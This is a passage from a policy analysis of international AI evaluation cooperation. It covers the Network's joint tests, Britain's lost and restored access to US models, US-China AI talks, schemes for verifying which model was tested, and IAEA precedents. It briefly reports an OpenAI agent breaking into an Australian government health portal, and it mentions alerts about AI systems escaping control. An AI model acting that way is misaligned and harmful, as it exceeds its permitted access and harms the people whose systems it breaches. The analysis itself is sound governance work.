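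The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. The reports don't mention Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises.

Kenya's role nevertheless grew. In the second exercise, its staff checked answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis of that language. In the third, they also built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. France was the only other member outside the leadership to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and set the rules for scoring them.

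Canada's role was similar. Its staff translated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi material and helped study the cybersecurity results. Canada is rich, so a lack of money can't fully explain why some members ran models and others didn't. Both countries may have chosen to specialise, though Adan and colleagues acknowledge that public documents can't show whether they did. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. For example, the report on the first exercise names only the three leaders.

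### Can taking part make a country more dependent?

Adan and colleagues argue that wider access to evaluation can bring in more participants while entrenching their dependence on others. To support this, they studied twelve evaluation projects in Africa. African teams controlled both the design and the resources in two of them, the only two that the researchers rated highly independent. In one, Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used grant money to study speech recognition. In the other, South African universities analysed more than 115,000 tweets with their own computers and paid cloud services.

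Teams that designed a test but relied on computing credits or model access that a company could withdraw were only partly independent. Adan and colleagues say this pattern partly follows from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. It is still useful to know that control over design did not make up for a lack of control over resources in any of these projects.

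The evidence shows that dependence can persist as participation grows, but not that participation makes it worse. Showing that would require knowing what Kenya's institute could do alone before and after the exercises, or how it would have developed if it had stayed out. Its move from checking answers to designing tasks suggests that it gained skills, which would make it less dependent.

Joint work could still set a small institute back. Each report lists about four Kenyan staff as authors, and while they worked on a test that Singapore or Britain led, they had less time for Kenya's own priorities. Their government might also see its name on an international report and conclude that it doesn't need to buy computers or hire more testers.

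A division of labour can also be efficient. Kiswahili speakers who understand AI safety may be harder to find than a computer that can run the test, so it makes sense for Kenya to supply the speakers and Singapore the computer. But Kenya might not be able to repeat a test after a company updates its model, because the reports mention no right for Kenya to rerun its tasks. A member that can't test alone also loses more by leaving, so it has less power to change the terms.

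Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant receive direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise, including its scoring. Members should put the terms of access in writing and make them last several years. Participants should be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools they helped to build.

Some of this would be cheap. Sunbird's study used about 20 hours of high-end processor time. In another of the twelve projects, researchers in Barcelona analysed ultrasound scans from five African countries on a single consumer graphics card. The African hospitals that supplied the scans had no part in the analysis, but the price of hardware wasn't what kept them out. Frontier models need far more computing power, but a government can learn to design, run and score a test on a smaller model.

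Local control could also improve the results. The third exercise's automatic markers did worst on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India isn't a member of the Network, and Kenya didn't control the scoring. The records show that the people most likely to notice a bad mark in Kiswahili had little power to change the marking system, but they don't prove that this caused the errors.

### Why better-equipped institutes share

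Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the two institutes, which have the best access, should share some of what they know to build consensus, trust and capacity.

Consensus on methods would spare developers from meeting different expectations in each country. It would also make developers less likely to move to countries with weak standards. Both effects appeal particularly to a host state, which wants its companies to stay and to sell abroad.

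Trust matters because people in other countries may hold the British and American institutes responsible for dangers that only those institutes could have seen. By being open, the institutes can show that they take this responsibility seriously, which could make other governments more willing to cooperate on something more ambitious later.

The third and most practical reason is capacity. Even the leading institutes are short of staff, and partners can take on part of the work if the institutes share their research plans and methods with them. In the second exercise, for example, Kenya and Canada supplied expertise in languages that the leading institutes would have struggled to cover alone.

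Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could lead to a "monoculture" in which every institute uses the same methods and makes the same mistakes. In the first joint exercise, the teams found the fault in the maths test because they had worked separately and got different scores. If all three had copied Singapore's code, they would probably have agreed on the wrong answer.

The larger risks are that companies will stop trusting an institute that reveals their secrets, and that leaks will help rivals or criminals. Thurnherr therefore sorts information into three groups.

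| Recommendation | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons about running an institute, test standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research, detailed test methods, forecasts of AI abilities, results shared after a model's release |
| Don't share with the whole Network by default | Results from before release while the model is still unreleased, access to such models, company secrets, detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers |

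Thurnherr thinks institutes could still share items in the last group with particular allies. But that group includes the early warnings that other governments want most. The easiest information to share is mostly about methods, and if members publish it, outsiders get it too.

A partial solution is to share the warning without the evidence behind it. A host's institute could tell members that a model due within a month can attack a certain kind of software, without explaining how testers made it do so. Even this would reveal something about the developer's plans, so the institute might need the developer's permission in advance. Recipients would also have to trust a conclusion they couldn't check, which is easier if they have worked with the same testers before.

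### Five members compared

The members without leading developers differ greatly in what they can offer.

| Member | Can offer | Seeks |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Experienced testers, working relationships with American developers | Continued early access, a leading role in international standards |
| European Union | A large market and legal power over companies that sell there | Technical evidence it can use to enforce its law |
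| Japan | Testers, translation and language expertise | Technical exchange, better multilingual models, freedom to regulate in its own way |
| Singapore | A testing platform and experience of leading all three exercises | Protection from risks that cross borders, a say in the rules |
| Kenya | Kiswahili expertise and knowledge of local fraud risks | Skills, computing power, and tests that reflect its own risks |

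Britain is a borderline case. Thurnherr counts it as a home of frontier companies, and Google DeepMind is based in London, but DeepMind is American-owned. The United States blocked early access in 2026, which showed how much AISI relies on Washington's consent. AISI's expertise is still valuable to developers, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts confirm, so Britain has something to trade that most middle powers lack.

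Singapore has far less market power than the EU, but it has earned influence by leading part of every exercise and having its staff write the annotation guides that other members used. It seeks cooperation because it is a small, open country. In The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says that Singapore wants the benefits of AI but that the risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation.

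After a meeting on AI safety in November 2026, Japan's Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for more exchange between countries on assessing risks but said that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Shared test methods would suit that position better than a common licence. In April, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), Japan and France had encouraged their companies to work together on more varied AI models, especially multilingual ones. They also agreed to support AI development in other countries, and French President Emmanuel Macron backed Takaichi's wish to host an AI summit in Japan.

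#### The EU can use its own law

Unlike the other four, the EU has an alternative to an international evaluation body. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

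This makes the EU less dependent on what other members share. Suppose its law already provides two-fifths of the coverage-related benefit that it would otherwise get from an international body. In the participation model's starting case, that benefit (v1) falls from 10 to 6, so the EU gains from joining only once the body covers 67% of frontier capability, compared with 40% for a state without such a law.

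The law doesn't replace a testing body. The Commission's powers are strongest over models that developers sell in Europe, and a developer can delay a European launch or keep its best model for internal use. Developers may also be less candid when responding to a legal demand than in meetings like the weekly ones AISI held with OpenAI. The Commission still needs people who can recognise a poor test. Its AI Office ran cybersecurity tests in the third joint exercise but had no recorded role in designing them, so it has reason to keep learning from the British and Singaporean institutes.

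Other members gain from the EU's law too. If the Commission agreed to accept test results that met the Network's standards, developers would have a commercial reason to follow those standards. Neither Kenya nor Singapore could give developers that reason on its own.

#### Building a model together

Middle powers could also try to build advanced AI themselves. In November 2025 the Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, written by Yoshua Bengio and research centres in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The paper calls for countries to pool computing infrastructure, data and skilled people, because a few actors now hold most advanced AI capabilities. It describes cooperation as essential to other countries' sovereignty, competitiveness and security.

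A successful joint project would make its members host states. They could test their own model whenever they liked, and they would have something to offer the US government in negotiations. The project could also make an evaluation body viable without the largest host state. In the earlier example, a host state with 75% of frontier capability could keep everyone else from joining by refusing to join itself. If a joint project reduced that state's share to 55%, the others could together cover 45%, just above the 40% they need.

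A joint project to build an AI model would cost far more than a testing institute and might take years to produce a competitive model. If the model lagged well behind, members would learn little about the most dangerous systems by testing it. They would also have to agree on who pays, where to put the computers and who may use the model. A testing body is the more realistic choice for a country that needs help soon, and it would train some of the people a joint project would need.

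### Two calls for cooperation

In the autumn of 2026 governments signed two declarations on frontier AI. Neither is a treaty.

| | September Call, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Transparent safety protocols, mandatory testing before release, enough access for qualified independent evaluators | Public information on abilities, limits and known risks; independent evaluation; ways to interrupt a model; stronger internal oversight |
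| Governments | Common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | Confidential channels for whistleblowers, clearer liability for large-scale harm, including across borders |
| International work | Explore an institution that sets standards, enables verification and convenes states | A common risk framework, a public collection of test results, stronger early warning, and a study of a new cooperation mechanism |
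| First signatories | Leaders or ministers of 20 states, and the president of the European Commission | Six states, several AI companies and civil-society groups |

News reports give different numbers of signatories for the September Call. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government's version, published the next day, covered 21 countries. More states signed over the following weeks.

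Five of the Network's ten members were original signatories: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The other five are Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Signing was easiest for governments that would ask for access rather than give it. Germany, Spain, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates also signed, so demand for a stronger body extends beyond the Network.

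For poorer countries, the most valuable part of the September Call is probably its promise of scientific capacity and trusted evaluation in every region. Without that capacity, Kenya could receive a foreign institute's findings but could not test anything itself. But the Call doesn't identify who would pay, and no signatory accepted a specific share of the cost.

The Paris Call came out of a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers that President Macron held in Paris and by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the Call's terms, citing a statement from the French president's office. The common framework would build on existing arrangements and the Network's work. Evaluators would focus particularly on cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI systems.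 They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in one public place.

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended but weren't listed as signatories. The United States wasn't listed either, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. No official EU representative was on the list of participants, so dpa-AFX asked whether Macron was bypassing the EU.

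In a post quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), Macron said that everyone had made commitments, but the signatories include only six states. Two of them, Canada and France, are members of the Network. All except France had already signed the September Call.

The companies were the more important addition. Libnanews reports that Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. They thus accepted in writing that independent experts should evaluate their models. But the Élysée's statement included no timetable or penalties, so a company that decides an evaluator is unqualified, or that a result is too sensitive to publish, risks little more than criticism.

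The Paris Call also gives other governments little reason to sign. A public collection of test results would help Japan and Sierra Leone whether or not they joined. A confidential early-warning system could be limited to members, but the signatories promised only to strengthen existing warnings and study a new mechanism. If they built one that sent alerts about unreleased models to participating governments, others would have a strong reason to join.

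### Britain's plans for the G20

The UK will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. Stanciuc reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the presidency. After the Paris meeting, the British government said it would put AI at the forefront of its presidency, according to Libnanews. It wants to advance international standards and encourage uses of AI that help with major global problems, mentioning treatments for cancer and dementia. Burnham offered AISI's expertise.

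Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could train testers from other countries or let them work on its evaluations. This would help governments that have no access of their own to developers' models, and it could matter more to them than another declaration. Britain could do much of this without new legal powers or American permission, as long as the training used models with published weights.

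The G20 also includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover almost all frontier developers. But its declarations aren't legally binding, and governments with such different interests may find it easier to agree on shared methods than on access to unreleased models. Britain was not among the first signatories of either the September Call or the Paris Call. This may make it a more acceptable broker to other countries that stayed out, but it has made fewer promises than some of the countries it hopes to persuade.

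Moving the discussion to the G20 would change who has a say. Most of the Network's members belong to the G20, but Kenya is represented there only through the African Union. Singapore, which led part of every joint exercise, would need an invitation.

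## Why would the United States or China join, and why might they refuse?

The American government can already test American models without joining an international body. CAISI does so under voluntary agreements, and Congress could make the tests compulsory. China's government also has power over its developers, which must register most public chatbots with the authorities before launch. Each country would therefore join knowing more about its own models than the other members did, and with more secrets to protect. But a body without the two countries can test only a small share of frontier models, so other governments have to offer them something they can't get at home.

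### What the United States would risk

Suppose a new American model can find serious flaws in software that hospitals and power companies use around the world. Until the software is repaired, anyone who learns of the flaws would know which systems to target. If each of the Network's nine other members had an independent 2% chance of leaking the findings, the chance that at least one would leak them is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. The findings would also show those governments how good American agencies might now be at breaking into computers, since the agencies can use the model too.

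Keeping quiet also puts American companies at risk, because they depend on British and Japanese suppliers, and an attacker who breaks into a supplier may reach its customers. Delaying is therefore more attractive to Washington than refusing outright, since it can repair American systems first and tell its allies a few weeks later.

An international body would also make access less useful to the United States as a bargaining tool. As long as access depends on separate deals, the United States can grant it to one ally, refuse it to another, and ask for something in return. Common rules would require it to treat all members alike, and withdrawing access from one could start a dispute with the rest.

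### What the United States could gain

The United States can learn a lot about Chinese models on its own. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so CAISI can download the models and test them without permission. The United States would learn more from an international body only about the models that Chinese companies keep private, and only if China joined and submitted the right ones.

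Even so, a joint verdict on a Chinese model could be more useful than a verdict from the United States alone. If CAISI reports that the model is easy to misuse, a ministry in Brazil may suspect that Washington just wants to sell it an American product. The ministry would have less reason for suspicion if testers from Singapore and Kenya reached the same result.

Common standards could help American companies abroad. In the earlier example, a host state with 75% of frontier capability would gain 4.5 a year from joining, less than the cost of 6. If common standards saved its companies the equivalent of another 2, the total gain would be 6.5, more than the cost. But the saving depends on foreign governments making tests compulsory, and few have done so.

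A common body could also assure the United States that foreign developers were taking the same precautions as American ones. This matters most to a government that wants to slow its own companies but fears losing ground. The Trump administration instead wants American companies to keep their lead. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says this lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using.

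President Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, but also that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Other governments could use his remaining two years or so in office to build a body that a later administration would want to join.

### The dispute over British access

In June 2026 the US government showed it was willing to cut off foreign users of American models when it issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline to comply. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, describes a temporary halt on security grounds.

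A rule based on nationality is particularly awkward for an international body because it would exclude a British or Kenyan tester even from tests in CAISI's offices. A rule that only required the weights to stay in the United States would let foreign testers travel there to run tests.

A few months later, in September, Henry de Zoete, the director of Britain's AISI, told a parliamentary committee that his institute had not had access to Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The company also said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, the Greek news site Enikos reports. De Zoete said AISI had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

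A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

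That last claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra. The US government may have finished its own review of Astra before AISI received the model, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied.

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. Mythos 5.1 is the only one de Zoete is known to have mentioned.

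Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was at the United Nations that week promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety. He wanted a "single set of global principles and standards", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Rozen, writing for Reuters, got no immediate comment from spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI or Anthropic. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, the reversal followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The next day Narayan said publicly that Britain had worked with the US government to keep AISI's access to the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit reported that he credited a recent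 summit with King Charles III, which brought together ministers and technology executives.

Some parts of this story have much better support than others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AISI did not have access to Mythos 5.1 | De Zoete's letter to a parliamentary committee |
| The White House asked companies to hold models back | Politico's unnamed sources, and an unnamed British official who confirmed it to Bloomberg |
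| The aim was to secure American systems first | One unnamed American official |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | An inference, since Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report |
| AISI will have early access again | Narayan's public statement |
| Narayan's lobbying changed American policy | The Telegraph's report |

Press reports describe an informal request from the White House, and nobody has published a legal order. If Anthropic withheld the model because of that request, the request was enough to override a relationship that had lasted for years. Companies that need the government's goodwill for contracts and export permission have good reason to comply with such requests.

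The participation model shows that unreliable access can make membership not worthwhile. Suppose a body covers 60% of frontier capability in years when the host state cooperates and 10% in years when it doesn't. Membership is then worth 8 to other governments in the first case and 3 in the second, and costs 6 in both. If the host withdraws its consent one year in three, the average value is 6.33, and joining is barely worthwhile. If it withdraws every other year, the average is 5.5, and the other governments should stay out. These averages may overstate the value of membership, because a host is most likely to withdraw consent when a model is unusually dangerous, which is when the other governments most need to see it.

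Britain recovered its access with help from ministers, the king and the world's best-funded testing institute, a campaign Kenya could not have mounted. When asked how long the arrangement would last, even Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The American official's stated reason leaves room for a compromise, since the US government could secure its own systems first and then share the model with allies. Sharing becomes less useful to allies the longer the review takes. If the US government takes three weeks of a 30-day testing period, AISI has nine days left, and if the review ends on launch day, AISI has no time to test the model before release.

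### Light rules and voluntary promises

The Trump administration has also tried to shape what other countries do about AI. At a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September 2026, it won support for guidelines called the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that all the G20 countries, including China and Russia, endorsed them.

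Under the principles, which are not binding, governments should write sector-specific rules and avoid creating new AI regulators. They should work more closely with industry to vet new technologies, and consider what is lost by delaying useful products. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) emphasises other parts of the text, such as investing in research and helping companies bring inventions to market. The ministers' wider statement also has a section on AI standards.

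An international body that only shares test methods could fit these principles, because it would not be a regulator. CAISI already does something close to vetting technology with industry. A body that certified models or could delay a release would be much harder to defend under these principles.

The ministers' endorsement was a weak commitment. Nineteen days later, leaders from Germany, Canada, Australia and the EU, all G20 members, signed the September Call, which proposes a new international institution. At Chapel Hill, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, supported innovation but warned of attacks by uncontrolled models and asked for close international coordination, according to InfoCom. Altman and Hassabis also said international standards and oversight were needed.

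As of early December, only ministers had endorsed the principles. G20 leaders were due to consider adopting them at their summit later that month. If the leaders adopt them, Britain will begin its G20 presidency with a recent agreement against creating new regulators. It would then be easier for Burnham to give existing institutes more work than to propose a new agency.

At home, the administration has relied mainly on promises. In the White House accord, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors of their own choosing, but nothing enforces the agreement, and its reported terms give foreign institutes no role. American officials may see less need for an international body because each company will already have an auditor. But the accord could also make it easier to join one later if those auditors adopted the Network's test methods and the companies let other governments see the results.

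According to Rozen, the administration's new AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. A government that collects these reports would have useful information to exchange with other governments, if it can remove company secrets first.

### What China wants

Other countries founded the Network. Its members include the United States and many of its allies, and they have already written its first guide to testing. If invited to become the eleventh member, China would be asked to accept methods it had no part in choosing.

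China has been more willing to cooperate where it negotiates as an equal. It endorsed the American-drafted Carolina Principles in the G20, where it is a full member. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and Bessent jointly led the two countries' AI dialogue in September 2026, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). To attract China as a member, a body could offer it a share in designing tests from the beginning, though some existing members might object.

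China also wants access to American technology. Shortly before ministers endorsed the Carolina Principles, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over AI. Eastland reports that the account criticised Anthropic for keeping its most powerful models from China.

The dispute over chips is more serious. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". But on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. An evaluation body could hardly attract China by offering chips, because the United States, its most powerful member, would be trying to stop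 China from getting them.

The body could offer China warnings about software flaws, since Chinese hospitals would need the fixes as much as American hospitals would. An American official might worry that Chinese hackers would use a warning to attack systems before they were fixed. The best time to share a warning would be after a fix is ready but before criminals have had time to find the flaw.

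Inspections would carry a risk for China too. American testers would want to know which chips a Chinese model had used and how many its developer owned. The answers could help the US government find gaps in its export controls.

American testers can study a Chinese model in detail when its developer publishes the weights, but Chinese testers can see much less of the leading American companies' models because those companies keep their weights secret. Equal access would therefore give China more new information than it would give the United States. Chinese officials have a reason to ask for it, but they would need to offer something else in return, such as tests of unpublished models.

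#### An organisation of China's own

China can influence AI governance without joining the Network. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered Shanghai as the headquarters. China's stated aims for it were to deepen cooperation on innovation, help developing countries benefit from AI, and coordinate countries' strategies, rules and technical standards.

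The organisation's aims did not include testing models before release. Judging by those aims, it belongs near the bottom of the scale of authority, where members agree on methods and each decides how to use them. It could add testing later, but its members would first need laboratories, staff and permission from developers.

China invited any willing country to take part. Open entry strengthens China's claim to speak for developing countries, many of which are not members of the Network. Open entry suits an organisation that offers training and standards, but not one that shares dangerous findings, because a government could join to learn how to defeat a model's safeguards.

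A developing country could belong to both groups, so it would mainly have to choose where to send its few specialists. If the Shanghai group offered computing power and models that work in local languages, while the Network offered a chance to check other people's translations, many governments would put their effort into the Shanghai group. This competition might push the Network to share more. It could also leave developers with two sets of tests, unless the groups agreed on common methods for routine tests.

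### Proving that a test used the real model

Suppose China reports that its newest model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. American officials would wonder whether the testers had used that model or a weaker one, whether they had tried hard to draw out its abilities, and whether China had stronger models it had not mentioned. Chinese officials would have the same doubts about an American report.

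The simplest proof would be to hand over the model, but then the rival would have the weights. In 2025 researchers working on AI treaties described ways to prove more while revealing less. The designs differ, but the main steps could look like this:

1. The developer runs its model's weights through a mathematical function that produces a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing even one weight changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. The developer gives the hash to the other government.
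2. Experts from both countries inspect a small group of computers and cut it off from outside networks. The developer loads the model there, and the computers calculate the hash again. If the two match, the loaded model is the one that the developer declared.
3. Both teams run agreed tests. The computers release the results but keep the weights inside.
4. In the data centres that serve its customers, the developer keeps hashes of the requests and the model's answers. Inspectors choose some at random. The developer then runs the original requests again on the inspected computers, where the tested model should give the same answers.

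Without the random checks, a developer could submit a harmless model for testing and sell another. If it secretly used a different model for 1% of its requests, 100 random checks would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of those requests, and 500 checks would have a 99% chance. If it did so for only 0.1% of requests, 500 checks would have just a 39% chance. That is a serious gap, because someone designing a weapon might need only a few answers.

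The same model can also give slightly different answers on different computers, because some computers round numbers differently. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, which might let a cheat pass off a modified model as the original.

Both countries would also need to trust the computers used for testing. Confidential computing can produce a signed statement of which model a chip has loaded, but the signature relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the chip, and officials in each country would be reluctant to trust a manufacturer from the other. They could agree to use simpler machines that both sides had examined, or to pick ordinary machines at random from a large stock, but either option would be slower and more expensive than normal testing.

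Random checks also cover only the work that the developer records, so they would miss a model running in a secret data centre. To find one, governments would have to track chips, measure electricity use at large sites, and rely on intelligence services and whistleblowers. Even then, a genuine test of the real model could miss an ability if the testers were unskilled, so each country would want its own experts present.

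The amount of proof that a government needs depends on what its rival shares.

| What they share | How the recipient can check it | Main reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Try them on its own models | They may show which abilities worry the sender |
| Software flaws that a model found | Look for the flaws | The recipient may use them in an attack |
| Alerts about an AI system that has escaped control | Search its networks for the intruder | An alert admits a failure |
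| Test results for an unreleased model | Inspect the test and the computers | They show how advanced the model is |
| A promise to slow development | Monitor data centres continuously | Inspectors may learn military and commercial secrets |

Two rivals could begin exchanging test methods and alerts with no inspection system at all.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun with those easier exchanges. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026, the eighth round of their trade talks included an AI dialogue for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for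 incidents involving AI.

The alert channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. According to CNA, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June and gained access to files, and Australian officials disclosed the breach three months later. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning could stop them from retaliating.

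But each side has a reason to keep quiet, because sending an alert would mean admitting that a developer in its country had lost control of a system, and might reveal what the system could do. A country has the strongest reason to warn the other when the other will probably discover the intrusion anyway. As of mid-November, neither country had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

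The talks may also cover evaluation. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says he expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be similar to the Network's work on methods. Neither government would have to show the other a model, and each could decide which practices to adopt.

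Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, whatever an AI system recommends. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. The promise requires little of a government that already wants its officers to make such decisions. Both leaders may well mean to keep it, but neither could easily tell if the other had broken it.

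Holding the AI talks within the trade talks lets negotiators exchange a concession on one subject for a gain on another, and it involves senior officials from both governments. But it also exposes the AI talks to every trade dispute. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and China had threatened to retaliate against the latest chip controls. An evaluation body with its own staff and budget might keep operating during such a dispute.

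United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of their next AI dialogue. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. In early December, it was still unconfirmed whether the meeting had taken place.

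Abiri's topic would suit two governments that don't want to share their models. Each could require its own developers to run certain tests before a release, and the dialogue could focus on which ones. Other countries would have no say, although their citizens would use many of the models. The Network could give them a say by offering its own methods as a starting point, since the United States has already helped to write them. China would probably want to change some of those methods before agreeing to use them.

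## What has kept members in comparable institutions?

No international body has tested AI models for long enough to show whether its members will stay. Institutions in other fields have had decades to work out how to keep their members. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material. Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept security certificates issued in other member countries. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations reviews American power plants. Under a World Health Organization (WHO) scheme, countries share flu viruses in return for vaccines and money.

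### Nuclear help in return for inspections

A country that wants a research reactor, or radiation equipment for cancer patients, can ask the IAEA for materials, equipment and training. Under the IAEA's 1956 Statute, the country must promise that the help will serve no military purpose, and it must accept inspections of the project. Inspectors may go at any time to the places, records and people they need to check. If they find a violation, the agency's board reports it to all members and to the United Nations Security Council. If the country doesn't correct the violation within a reasonable time, the board can stop the help and ask for the materials back.

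The International Atomic Energy Agency now carries out most of its inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material, whether or not the agency helped them get it. A government that stops asking the agency for help must therefore still accept inspections.

The founders also sought to bring in the states with the most advanced nuclear industries. The Statute could take effect only after eighteen states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. It reserves ten seats on the board for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. Other members elect most of the rest, with fixed numbers for each region.

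The agency now has about 180 members and gives technical help to about 150 countries and territories. It provides this help through a series of projects, so most members would always lose something by leaving. The help may also win over reluctant governments. There is statistical evidence that countries that disagree with American policy are more likely to receive help, and more of it, while they sit on the board or after they make important nuclear concessions.

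It is hard to say how many members would leave the IAEA if its technical help ended. Any member can withdraw by giving written notice, but it would still have its treaty duties, and countries that sell reactors and fuel usually insist on inspections too. North Korea shows that technical help alone can be too weak to keep a member that values what it is hiding more. In June 1994 the board suspended most technical help to North Korea for obstructing inspectors, and North Korea left the agency within days.

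Technical help could also defeat the purpose of the inspections by teaching a country skills that it could use to build a bomb. Earlier studies had looked at nuclear help between governments and left out the agency's programme, although it was the most widely available source. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) collected data on the agency's projects and used statistical models to test whether states that received help were more likely to start pursuing weapons. After 1972, states that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers making reactor fuel and handling it after use, were significantly more likely to do so.

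The result doesn't prove that the help caused the weapons programmes. Few states have started one, so a handful of cases can determine the result. A government that already wants a bomb also has good reason to ask for fuel-cycle projects, which would produce the same pattern even if it learned nothing from them.

Other scholars doubt that civilian help is so dangerous. Hymans (2011), who studied Yugoslavia, argues that it may often hamper a developing country's capacity to make weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) accepts that energy programmes bring some relevant skills but finds that other forces make proliferation less likely. Many of these come from governments that feared the spread of weapons and acted to prevent it, so their efforts may partly explain why it has been rare. If this is right, Brown and Kaplow's finding supports watching fuel-cycle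 projects closely but gives little reason to end technical help.

An AI evaluation body that trains testers would face a similar problem on a smaller scale, because someone who learns to get dangerous instructions out of a model could misuse that skill.

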